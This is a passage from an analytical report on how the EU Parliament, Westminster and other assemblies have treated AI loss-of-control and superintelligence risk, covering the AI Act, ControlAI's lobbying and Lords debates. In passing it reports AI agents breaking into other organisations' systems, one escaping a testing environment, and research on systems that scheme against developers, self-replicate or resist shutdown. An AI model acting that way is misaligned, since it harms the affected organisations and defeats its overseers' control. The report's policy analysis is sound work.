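After the December deal, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". It did prevail on the main question, since the Act imposes legal duties with fines, whereas three of the EU's largest governments had wanted codes of conduct without penalties. The Act also includes the 10^25 threshold, as Parliament had wanted, although the Commission can change it later. The Council would probably not have gone this far if Parliament's negotiators had given way in November.

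Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded nearly the opposite, that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" and diluted the rules. The two judgements are compatible because they use different baselines. Agence Europe compared the deal with what the three governments had asked for, but the Act is weaker than Parliament's position of June 2023. It requires only developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the dangers, whereas Parliament had wanted to require this of every foundation-model developer. The Act also does not make independent audits compulsory.

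Other institutions supplied much of the design. The Council was the first to adopt a position that covered general-purpose AI. Parliament had proposed tiered rules, but the top tier for the most capable models emerged in the trilogues, and the Commission put together the compromise. The codes of practice look like a concession to the three governments, though they are backed by law.

Parliament also had less to do with including loss of control as a risk. Its June 2023 list of risks did not mention loss of control, and its main concern throughout was fundamental rights. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) credits Parliament with adding a rights agenda to the product-safety law, against pressure from the Commission. Concern about extreme risks was growing elsewhere at the time. Benifei cited Britain's AI safety summit and an American executive order, both from autumn 2023, as reasons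 for the EU to reach a deal. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or escape human intentions, but the experts who drafted the code made loss of control a risk that every signatory with a frontier model must assess.

### National security stays with the member states

Under the EU treaties, each member state is solely responsible for its own national security. The Act therefore does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model sold to the public is still covered if an army also buys it, but the army's own system is not.

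The Act's main legal basis is the treaty article on the single market, so Parliament had to deal with catastrophic risk as a matter of product safety. A company that wants to sell a model in the EU must look for ways the model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, much as a carmaker must check the brakes. The Act addresses the dangers of misuse and loss of control without claiming that the state is under threat or that anyone needs exceptional powers.

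Treating the AI Act as a single-market law almost certainly made agreement easier. Such laws need only a qualified majority in the Council, and blocking one takes at least four governments, so France, Germany and Italy could not block the Act without another ally. Most decisions on foreign and security policy require unanimity, and Parliament has little say in them compared with its power over single-market laws.

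The December talks support the same conclusion, though the evidence is imperfect because negotiators already had a compromise on models when they began. Negotiations over the models took less than a day. Police and security uses of AI were harder to agree on because the governments wanted more exemptions and Parliament wanted more prohibitions. Near the end of the talks, there was still "strong disagreement" over law enforcement, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

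But the product-safety approach also left a gap, because the rules apply to placing a model on the market. As Gstrein and colleagues note, the definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping. This matters less for misuse, since criminals mostly need a model that somebody has released or sold. A company could lose control of a model earlier, while still training it or testing it internally.

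The remedies are similarly limited. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but this would not stop a copy from running in an American data centre. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also points out that the special duties apply to models, not to AI systems in general. An AI agent is a model with added tools and permissions, which can greatly affect how much damage it can do.

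### What members have said since

In November 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in European integration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that Parliament wanted the EU to lead efforts towards an international agreement on technologies that affect security and society worldwide, similar to the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the resolution deals with elections, public administration and the EU institutions' own use of AI. The article does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. The resolution expresses Parliament's opinion, which the Commission and the governments are free to disregard.

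Parliament had been more explicit about human control in a resolution of January 2021, which passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The resolution demanded that people be able to correct or disable an AI system that behaves unexpectedly, as Novinata.bg's *Насоки за използване на изкуствения интелект за военни и цивилни цели* reported. This requirement is close to the usual definition of keeping control. The resolution also called for a ban on "killer robots" and said that a human must always make the decision to select a target and kill. Parliament could be this direct about military AI partly because the resolution was not binding. Three months later, the Commission left military uses out of its proposal for the AI Act.

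Letters from members carry less weight because they represent only those who sign. Members who had worked on the Act sent the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, while experts were still drafting the code of practice. The letter concerned the meaning of systemic risk. A draft of the code had made it optional to assess some risks to rights and society. The letter cited passages of the Act on bias, disinformation and threats to democratic values, so its signatories were defending Parliament's older concerns more than warning about a loss of control over AI.

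The incidents of 2026 have led members to pay more attention to security. That spring Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on its Mythos model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). In October members debated whether AI developers should pay for the damage when someone uses their models for hacking. Left-wing and Green members wanted a new law that would treat developers like manufacturers of ordinary goods, while the centre-right wanted less bureaucracy and more private investment, according to 72news.ru's *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (2026), which drew on Politico.

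The Commission had proposed liability rules in 2022 and dropped them in 2025. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called dropping them a big mistake. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the governments and Parliament had failed to agree on the rules. Under co-decision, Parliament can veto a law but cannot make the governments agree to one, and Parliament was itself divided on these rules.

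### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on sale. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require corrections and impose fines.

Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone other parts of the Act. Talks broke down in April over machinery and medical devices, but Parliament later approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*. Most rules for high-risk uses will now start in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028. The delay does not cover the rules for the most powerful models, which were not in the 2021 proposal.

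The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted in October, when the Commission was reviewing the replies, that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

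The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a testing environment. The office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

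## Cross-party declarations on superintelligence

The European Parliament could block the AI Act until it got some of what it wanted, but members at Westminster had no AI bill to block or amend in 2025 because the government had not published the one it had promised. Many of them instead signed a statement written by the campaign group ControlAI, which also collected the signatures. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, including members of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

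### The text of the British statement

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. The signatories first observe that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then praise specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine. Next, they claim that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". Finally, they say that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by delivering on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

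The declaration is cleverly drafted to be easy to sign. Signatories don't have to claim that AI might kill everyone, only that well-qualified people have warned it might. The promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy, and a Conservative can sign to embarrass ministers for not keeping it. Although the signatories use the language of national security, they ask for an ordinary Act of Parliament, not emergency powers.

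The statement does not call for a ban on superintelligence, or even a pause. It does not define superintelligence or explain how such a system would compromise security. It also does not specify who would regulate the most powerful systems, which systems those are, or by when the law should pass. The security claim fits the control frame best, but a member who mainly fears that China will build superintelligence first could also agree with it.

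ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the organisation's own goal is national laws banning the development of superintelligence, and international agreements modelled on those that restrict nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), he argues that merely slowing development would not address the danger.

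Some signatories agree with him. One of them argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that the promised bill should make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. The same writer had signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 appeal for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Several British and European parliamentarians also signed that appeal, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Another signatory of the ControlAI statement, the Labour peer Philip Hunt, called for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

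Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who was leading the campaign in Parliament by July 2026, had rather different aims. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI, because the country relied completely on American and Chinese models. The first two aims belong to the control frame, but the third is much closer to the rivalry frame. A text that all these people can sign attracts more signatures, but the number of signatures is then weaker evidence of which policy they support.

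### Who signed, and when

ControlAI began contacting members in December 2024, when it knew nobody in Parliament. By mid-May 2025, one of its advisers had briefed more than 70 members across the four legislatures, and about a third of them, roughly 25, had signed. According to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025), the total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025. Officials responded that existing frameworks already regulated AI.

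The number of supporters reached 125 on 5 May 2026, and Ahmed still gave it as "more than 125" in an article at the end of July. So the campaign gained about eight supporters a month in its first year, then about five a month, and perhaps very few after that. ControlAI may have run out of members who were easy to persuade, or its advisers may have been busy with the measures some signatories had started to propose.

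Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's public list from about the same time has slightly fewer names: 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Welsh Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly.

The devolved members should be counted separately because their legislatures have no power over national security and could not pass the law the statement calls for. Scotland and Wales also held elections two days after the 5 May count, so some of these signatories have presumably left office. Several signatories in the Lords were hereditary peers. Their right to sit ended in 2026, although some hereditary members returned as life peers, as the House of Lords Library notes.

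ControlAI's list does not give parties, but the 2024 election results show which party each MP stood for. Of the 44 MPs on the list, 25 were elected for Labour, five for the Scottish National Party, four each for the Greens and Plaid Cymru, three for the Conservatives, and one each for the Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the SDLP. The Greens and Plaid Cymru won four seats each that year, so all their MPs signed. Three of the 121 Conservatives elected signed, and no Reform UK MPs did.

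The support is cross-party, but in the Commons it comes mainly from Labour and the smaller parties of the left and centre. The Lords list has more Conservatives with experience of government, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Natalie Evans, a former leader of the House. Des Browne, who sat on the Lords committee on extreme risks, also signed.

### From a cold email to a bill

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, the adviser who gave most of the early briefings, explains that she first looked for members who were already interested in AI, but this was slow. Writing to the others worked better than she had expected. When members did not reply, she kept writing, because they receive so many messages that success often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her.

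A member who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two advisers. García Martínez recommends against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the member will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she hands over the one-sentence expert warning of 2023, on which the British statement relies, and lets the member read the list of signatories.

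Then she explains that programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas AI systems learn from data in ways that their developers do not really understand. She points out that companies must show that a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. She also brings press cuttings, research on AI systems that scheme against their developers, and a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. At the end she asks the member to support the statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

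By May 2026 the share of members who signed after a briefing had risen from a third to almost half. Emails from the public were much less effective. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

ControlAI treats signing as a middle step, followed by public statements and parliamentary action. It says its work led to two Lords debates in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed, proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers, drafted with the group's help. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and at least 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it in the letter Stan reported. Within two years the campaign had moved from a text about regulation to a bill for a ban, and some of the same members supported both.

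The group employed between nine and fifteen people during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom focused on British politicians. Its founder calls the budget small compared with the problem. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the technology figures who back the campaign, but does not give the other names or any sums. Tallinn has long been a major donor to work on the dangers of AI.

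### An evaluation by the campaign's allies

The most detailed assessment of the outreach appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing which causes and charities do the most good. Its authors, one of whom writes as lgonza, belong to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which trains volunteers in ControlAI's methods. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and call it an obvious potential conflict of interest.

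The paper compares ControlAI with eight other well-known and fairly successful British campaigns. These include the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on European Union membership; the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to get a climate change law; and Zero Hour, which has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. For each campaign, the paper records how many politicians joined, how long recruiting them took, the number of staff and any initial advantages, such as founders with friends in Parliament. The main outcome is the number of signatures, though the paper also mentions the debates and the amendment.

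They estimate that ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year (31 per full-time adviser), compared with 87 for the People's Pledge and 45 for Zero Hour. ControlAI began without any of the six advantages they looked for. They conclude that funding more of this outreach is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for anyone who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

The People's Pledge figure covers only MPs, whereas ControlAI's 94 includes peers and devolved members. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 46 in sixteen months, or some 35 a year, which is less than half the pace of the People's Pledge. The claim about efficiency is also doubtful. Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, so it recruited between 22 and 45 politicians a year per person, and ControlAI's figure of 31 falls within that range.

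Still, 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, while hardly any members had thought about superintelligence before ControlAI wrote to them. ControlAI's recruitment was impressive for a small team with an unfamiliar subject. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness goes well beyond this evidence, which includes no estimate of how much a signature reduces the risk of extinction.

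They acknowledge several other gaps. Some members might have reached the same view without a briefing, since AI was in the news anyway. The results might reflect this particular team's skill more than the method. Nobody yet knows whether the support will last through an election or lead to a law. They still think ControlAI was clearly the main reason that members spoke out, because parliamentarians in no other country had acknowledged the extinction risk as strongly. That argument is weak by itself, because Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit and elected a government that promised to regulate the most powerful models.

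### The Canadian statement

Canada is a better test of whether the briefings work because ControlAI repeated the method there with a single adviser, Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety scientist at a research institute in Montreal. ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and also testified before four parliamentary committees. According to House of Commons of Canada evidence, a witness asked the ethics committee for official recognition of superintelligence as "a national and global security threat".

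The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is much bolder than the British one. It defines superintelligence as AI that could undermine a country's security on its own, evade human oversight and destabilise relations between states. The signatories say protecting Canadians from superintelligence must be a national security priority, and they want Canada to negotiate an international prohibition with verification.

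More than 30 MPs and senators supported the statement at its launch, days before the federal government published its AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They included Liberals, Conservatives and senators from several groups. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. Those MPs probably make up more than half of the total, since the public list names only twelve other people.

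This is fairly good evidence that the method works outside Britain, and that politicians will sign a call for a ban if asked. But when a party signs as a group, the number of names overstates how many people the advisers persuaded individually.

The campaign has had less success elsewhere. In April 2026 the German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* had one named supporter, Matthias Mieves. Its text referred to protecting Germans from superintelligence but called for Canada to negotiate the ban, apparently because someone had copied the Canadian version and missed a word. In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices by spring 2026. It has since shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

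### What a signature is worth

Signing a statement is a small commitment for a member, since it takes a few minutes, binds nobody to a vote and, in this case, repeats a promise that the governing party had already made. The evaluation nonetheless rates the commitment as fairly high by the standards of such campaigns, because the subject is technical and the wording controversial. When ControlAI began, people told its staff that no lawmaker would accept such strong language. The argument has some merit, because a backbencher who talks about extinction may look foolish, though less so once a hundred colleagues have signed.

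Signatories' later actions are a better measure. By May 2026, the briefings had led to 20 public statements about extinction risk, by the evaluation's count, and 11 MPs had co-sponsored Sobel's amendment. Most of the 125 signatories had probably done nothing further in public.

Another problem is that one organisation supplies the evidence, the argument and the text to sign. ControlAI has also written a full draft bill, which it presented to Downing Street. The Canadian statement and Sobel's amendment use the same definition of superintelligence. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members in that position can't easily check what a visiting adviser says, which makes the objection stronger.

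ControlAI's defenders can answer that companies lobby too, and with far more money. The evaluation found at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The evaluation notes that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because the companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers. But some members told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. The head of MI5 and the AI Security Institute have also given warnings about control similar to ControlAI's, so the warning doesn't depend on ControlAI's word.

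The signatories also selected themselves. The success rate of almost one half covers only members who accepted a meeting and did not already support the campaign. Because it excludes everyone who ignored the emails, it does not measure support across Parliament. About 7 per cent of MPs signed. However, ControlAI wrote to all members, not just likely sympathisers, and a minister counting possible rebels does not need a representative sample.

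### Declarations that an assembly adopts by vote

When an assembly votes for a declaration, the text represents all its members, including those who would not have responded to a campaigner, so it has to satisfy many more people. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in Geneva on 17 October 2024.

The rapporteurs for the resolution were two members of parliament, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania. Twenty-six delegations, including those of China, Russia, Iran, India, France and Germany, proposed amendments to the draft, according to an IPU document. The IPU's committee on democracy and human rights then finalised the text. The rapporteurs presented it on the last day of the assembly to more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 parliaments, according to the Canadian Group's *The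 Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union’s resolution* (2024).

The IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024) contains very little about security in its 25 numbered points. The members call for international cooperation to increase the benefits of AI "while mitigating risks to humanity", and for cybersecurity standards to protect AI systems from attack. Most of the other points concern disinformation, discrimination, violence against women, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. The text mentions neither superintelligence nor loss of control. The members oppose the "international decoupling of data sets and AI models", which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a race between rival states.

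Parliamentarians from China, Russia and the NATO countries were unlikely to agree unanimously on anything stronger. The US Congress, whose laws matter most to the leading AI companies, is not a member of the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

The same committee returned to the subject in Istanbul in April 2026, noting in the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026) that more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI through laws, inquiries or new committees. It asked member parliaments to carry out the 13 recommendations of a declaration agreed in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, and to get independent expertise for their members and staff. The motion again treats AI as a matter of democracy and human rights.

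Smaller assemblies can adopt bolder texts. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. On 24 June 2026, the Assembly debated and adopted a resolution based on a report on AI and democracy that Deborah Bergamini, an Italian centre-right member, wrote for one of its committees.

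*Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, deals mostly with deepfakes, foreign interference and the power of technology companies. But the Assembly also warns of a "super" AI that could surpass human abilities, perhaps become conscious, and escape human control "with disastrous consequences". Its account of the danger is vaguer than that of campaigners such as García Martínez, who takes care to tell politicians that an AI system need not be conscious to scheme against its developers.

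The resolution goes further on policy than the British statement. Among fifteen requests to governments, the Assembly asks them to consider, though not to adopt, "a moratorium on the development of super AI". It also asks them to reflect on regulating AI for defence and national security, which the EU's AI Act excludes. The requests are not binding. The Assembly addressed them to the Council of Europe's members and observer states, which include the United States but not China.

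## Debates and questions at Westminster on uncontrollable AI

Between January and June 2026, members of both Houses repeatedly asked the government what it would do if people could no longer control AI. Several of them had signed the ControlAI statement, which ministers could ignore, but by custom ministers must answer members' questions. The government always replied, though it often did not address what the member had asked.

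### How an MI5 sentence became a question

In MI5's annual threat update on 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum warned of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said that AI might never "mean" us harm but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm. According to the House of Lords Library, he called himself a tech optimist and said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype. He didn't ask for a new law. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the risk.

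It is much harder for a minister to dismiss a warning about rogue AI from McCallum, the head of MI5, than one from a campaign group, because the government relies on his judgement of threats every day. In December 2025 an MP sent the science department a written question about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", using McCallum's phrase without naming him. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

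Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, then used both the phrase and the name in a question for short debate. In this procedure a peer asks the government one question, others speak briefly and a minister replies, without a vote. Fairfax asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable "given" the MI5 warning, so a minister who replied had to either accept the warning or contradict MI5.

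Lord Leong, the government whip who replied on 8 January, accepted the warning. He said advanced AI had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. But he interpreted the warning more mildly, saying it was about "responsibility" and not about panic or science fiction.

Fairfax, by contrast, had overstated McCallum's warning in his speech, which ControlAI had helped him prepare. He left out the words "potential future" when he quoted McCallum, then moved straight on to superintelligence and human extinction, which McCallum's passage on AI does not mention. He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Leong did not take up any of these requests, though he said that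 some experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive by 2030.

Other peers raised different worries. Beeban Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), was concerned about dependence on American suppliers and cited a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had given Palantir that week. Leong answered that Britain should aim for resilience and strategic advantage, not total self-reliance. Kidron also thought AI would evade control because people had built systems in which "no one is responsible", which is close to the passive route to loss of control. Natalie Bennett, a Green, was sceptical about human-level AI and talked mainly about power cuts, after one in Berlin had affected 45,000 households.

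### Regulation at the point of use

The government generally held that existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use". For example, the data protection regulator would handle AI that processes personal data, and the medicines regulator would handle AI in medical devices. This approach goes back to a 2023 Conservative white paper. Like the first draft of the EU's AI Act, it has the weakness of leaving nobody in charge of the underlying general-purpose model.

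Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, interrupted Leong to ask whether this gave developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one bill. His reply was a significant concession because it left open whether the most powerful models should be regulated at the point of use.

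Philip Hunt, a Labour peer, asked on 26 January what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister at the science department, first said that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable", as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records. Hunt quoted McCallum's sentence to her, along with a warning from the government's own AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Lloyd said that ministers took the institute's advice very seriously, and again pointed to regulating AI at the point of use.

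Clement-Jones asked why, 18 months after Labour had promised binding rules, it had not even published a consultation. Lloyd said ministers did not speculate about legislation in future sessions. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, wanted an assurance that the existing regulatory structures were adequate. Lloyd agreed that regulators needed enough expertise and described what the government was doing to provide it, but did not say the structures were adequate.

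Ministers relied heavily on the AI Security Institute in their replies. They said in January that it had tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd gave the same figure in June. They also said that companies had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But the institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot compel them to do anything. According to the House of Lords Library, the government had said in January 2025 that it intended to make the institute a statutory body and would consult on this. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbencher, raised the idea in both the January and June debates, and Lloyd did not respond to it either time.

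Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, exposed the gap most clearly when he asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute found a serious risk that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan's answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Iqbal Mohamed* page, referred to existing laws for particular sectors, such as the Procurement Act, which can keep a risky supplier out of public contracts. He named no power to stop a release, and there probably wasn't one.

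### The moratorium and the nuclear comparison

In his debate on 29 January, Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He argued that AI companies were racing because each feared its competitors would reach superintelligence first, so none would slow down alone. But he said that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its own infrastructure or weapons. He added that governments had reached a nuclear agreement in the 1980s despite the Cold War, and that over 98 per cent of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

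Clement-Jones added the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. This is the weakest of the precedents, since manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and refrigerants offered no military advantage. Hunt also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had just said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, a condition that made the promise fairly safe.

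The main objection to a moratorium was political. Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought one "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). She said the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president and was more likely to obstruct others who tried. Speakers said much less about whether China would join. Two crossbenchers, Tarassenko and Narendra Patel, also opposed the idea. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Tarassenko concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He instead backed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and wanted the government to consult on whether to require companies by law to open their models for testing. Patel wanted Britain to write its own rules and work with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea.

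Hunt answered that countries had agreed treaties in equally bad times, and that talks had to start somewhere. Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, suggested starting with the Commonwealth. Its members would be easier to persuade than Washington, but the leading American and Chinese developers are all based outside it.

Nick Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, used the nuclear comparison to argue against the moratorium. Building a bomb takes enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can see, yet North Korea still built one. He argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a "one-sided moratorium" might let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first. Hunt had proposed an international moratorium rather than a one-sided one, but Markham's point about hiding the work applies to both.

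Three weeks earlier, Zac Goldsmith, another Conservative, had made an argument that partly answers Markham's worry. The most advanced systems need state-of-the-art chips, which manufacturers make with a small number of very specialised machines and install in massive data centres. Governments could use the machines, chips and data centres to monitor and control development. Al-Qaeda has no obvious way to build such a data centre, but a hostile state might, so Markham's worry is stronger about governments than about terrorists. If the technology becomes cheaper, the chips will be less useful as a point of control.

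Browne, who had worked for years on nuclear disarmament, took up the comparison as he retired from the Lords, in a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, titled *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He called superintelligence a threat "analogous in scale" to nuclear war but thought it worse in two respects. Some of the scientists behind the first atomic test in 1945 had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. AI researchers, he wrote, have no such reassurance and no technical means in sight of controlling a system cleverer than its makers. His second point was that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off.

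The second difference is more persuasive, if superintelligence turns out as Browne describes it. The first is a good reason for caution, but the lack of a reassuring calculation doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. The physicists of 1945 could calculate the danger because they had a theory of how the explosion would behave. Nobody has an equivalent theory of superintelligence, so people who think the risk is small can't show that they're right either.

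Browne wanted Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states. Markham feared this kind of unilateral start, though Britain has less to lose from it than the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

### Leadership as protection

Lloyd responded to Hunt's debate at some length without using the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". She said that AI must remain "secure and controllable" and that the AI Security Institute's priorities included tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control. She listed the international bodies in which Britain was active. She also described the government's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, and said, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all."

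Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, saw this as a way to dismiss Hunt's proposal, which seems right. Lloyd argued that resilience depends on being competitive, and that it matters who builds and influences the models, data and infrastructure. She cited more than £500 million for British AI start-ups and five zones for new data centres.

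This answer uses the rivalry frame, although the question used the control frame. A strong domestic industry would help if an American supplier raised its prices or a foreign government cut off access. It would do little about a system that its own developers could not control, and having more developers might make such a system more likely. Leong had also told peers that month that American companies were the main providers of frontier models, so British leadership would have to consist largely of something other than providing those models.

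Testing is the best candidate for a source of British influence. Tarassenko said in June that when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a few launch partners, the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test it. This gives Britain real influence, which it has because the institute is good at its job, but the access depends on Anthropic's consent. It also came from work on safety, whereas most of the spending Lloyd listed was for growth.

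### Superintelligence by 2030, or never

On 3 February Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected AI to surpass human capabilities. Leong said that some experts believed this could happen by 2030 and that it would significantly affect the economy and national security, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Eight days earlier, Lloyd had questioned whether superintelligence was achievable. The two statements are compatible, but Leong's was more useful to Berger. She thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within the next couple of years, although he had only reported what some experts believed could happen by 2030.

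Kulveer Ranger, a Conservative with links to small AI firms, said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Tarassenko had described the disagreement more carefully the week before. He used a Google DeepMind scale that rates narrow and general systems separately on five levels, from "emerging" AI, which matches an unskilled person, to superhuman AI, which outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached the top level for narrow systems, while general AI was still at the first level. Some researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, thought superintelligence was fairly close, while others, such as Yann LeCun, thought it was a long way off.

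Dido Harding, a Conservative, had perhaps the best answer to these doubts. She wanted a commission on advanced AI because, in her view, the AI Security Institute studies what models can do and not what they should do. It would be similar to the committee on the ethics of human embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock led for the government in the early 1980s. Warnock's committee proposed a limit of 14 days on experiments when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two, so the rule was ready before anybody needed it. It has lasted for about 40 years.

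She proposed this in January, and again in an oral question and in the June debate. Ministers never accepted or rejected the proposal. The closest to a reply was Lloyd's remark that the institute's work with other research bodies was "bearing great fruit".

Leong told Berger that the government would "legislate where necessary", and told Tarassenko that the institute tested models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. He did not say what would happen to a model that crossed one. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law that makes developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a model. Leong said Colville was right to raise it and that the government must do more. He then talked about start-ups and training 10 million people in AI skills.

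### No definition of loss of control

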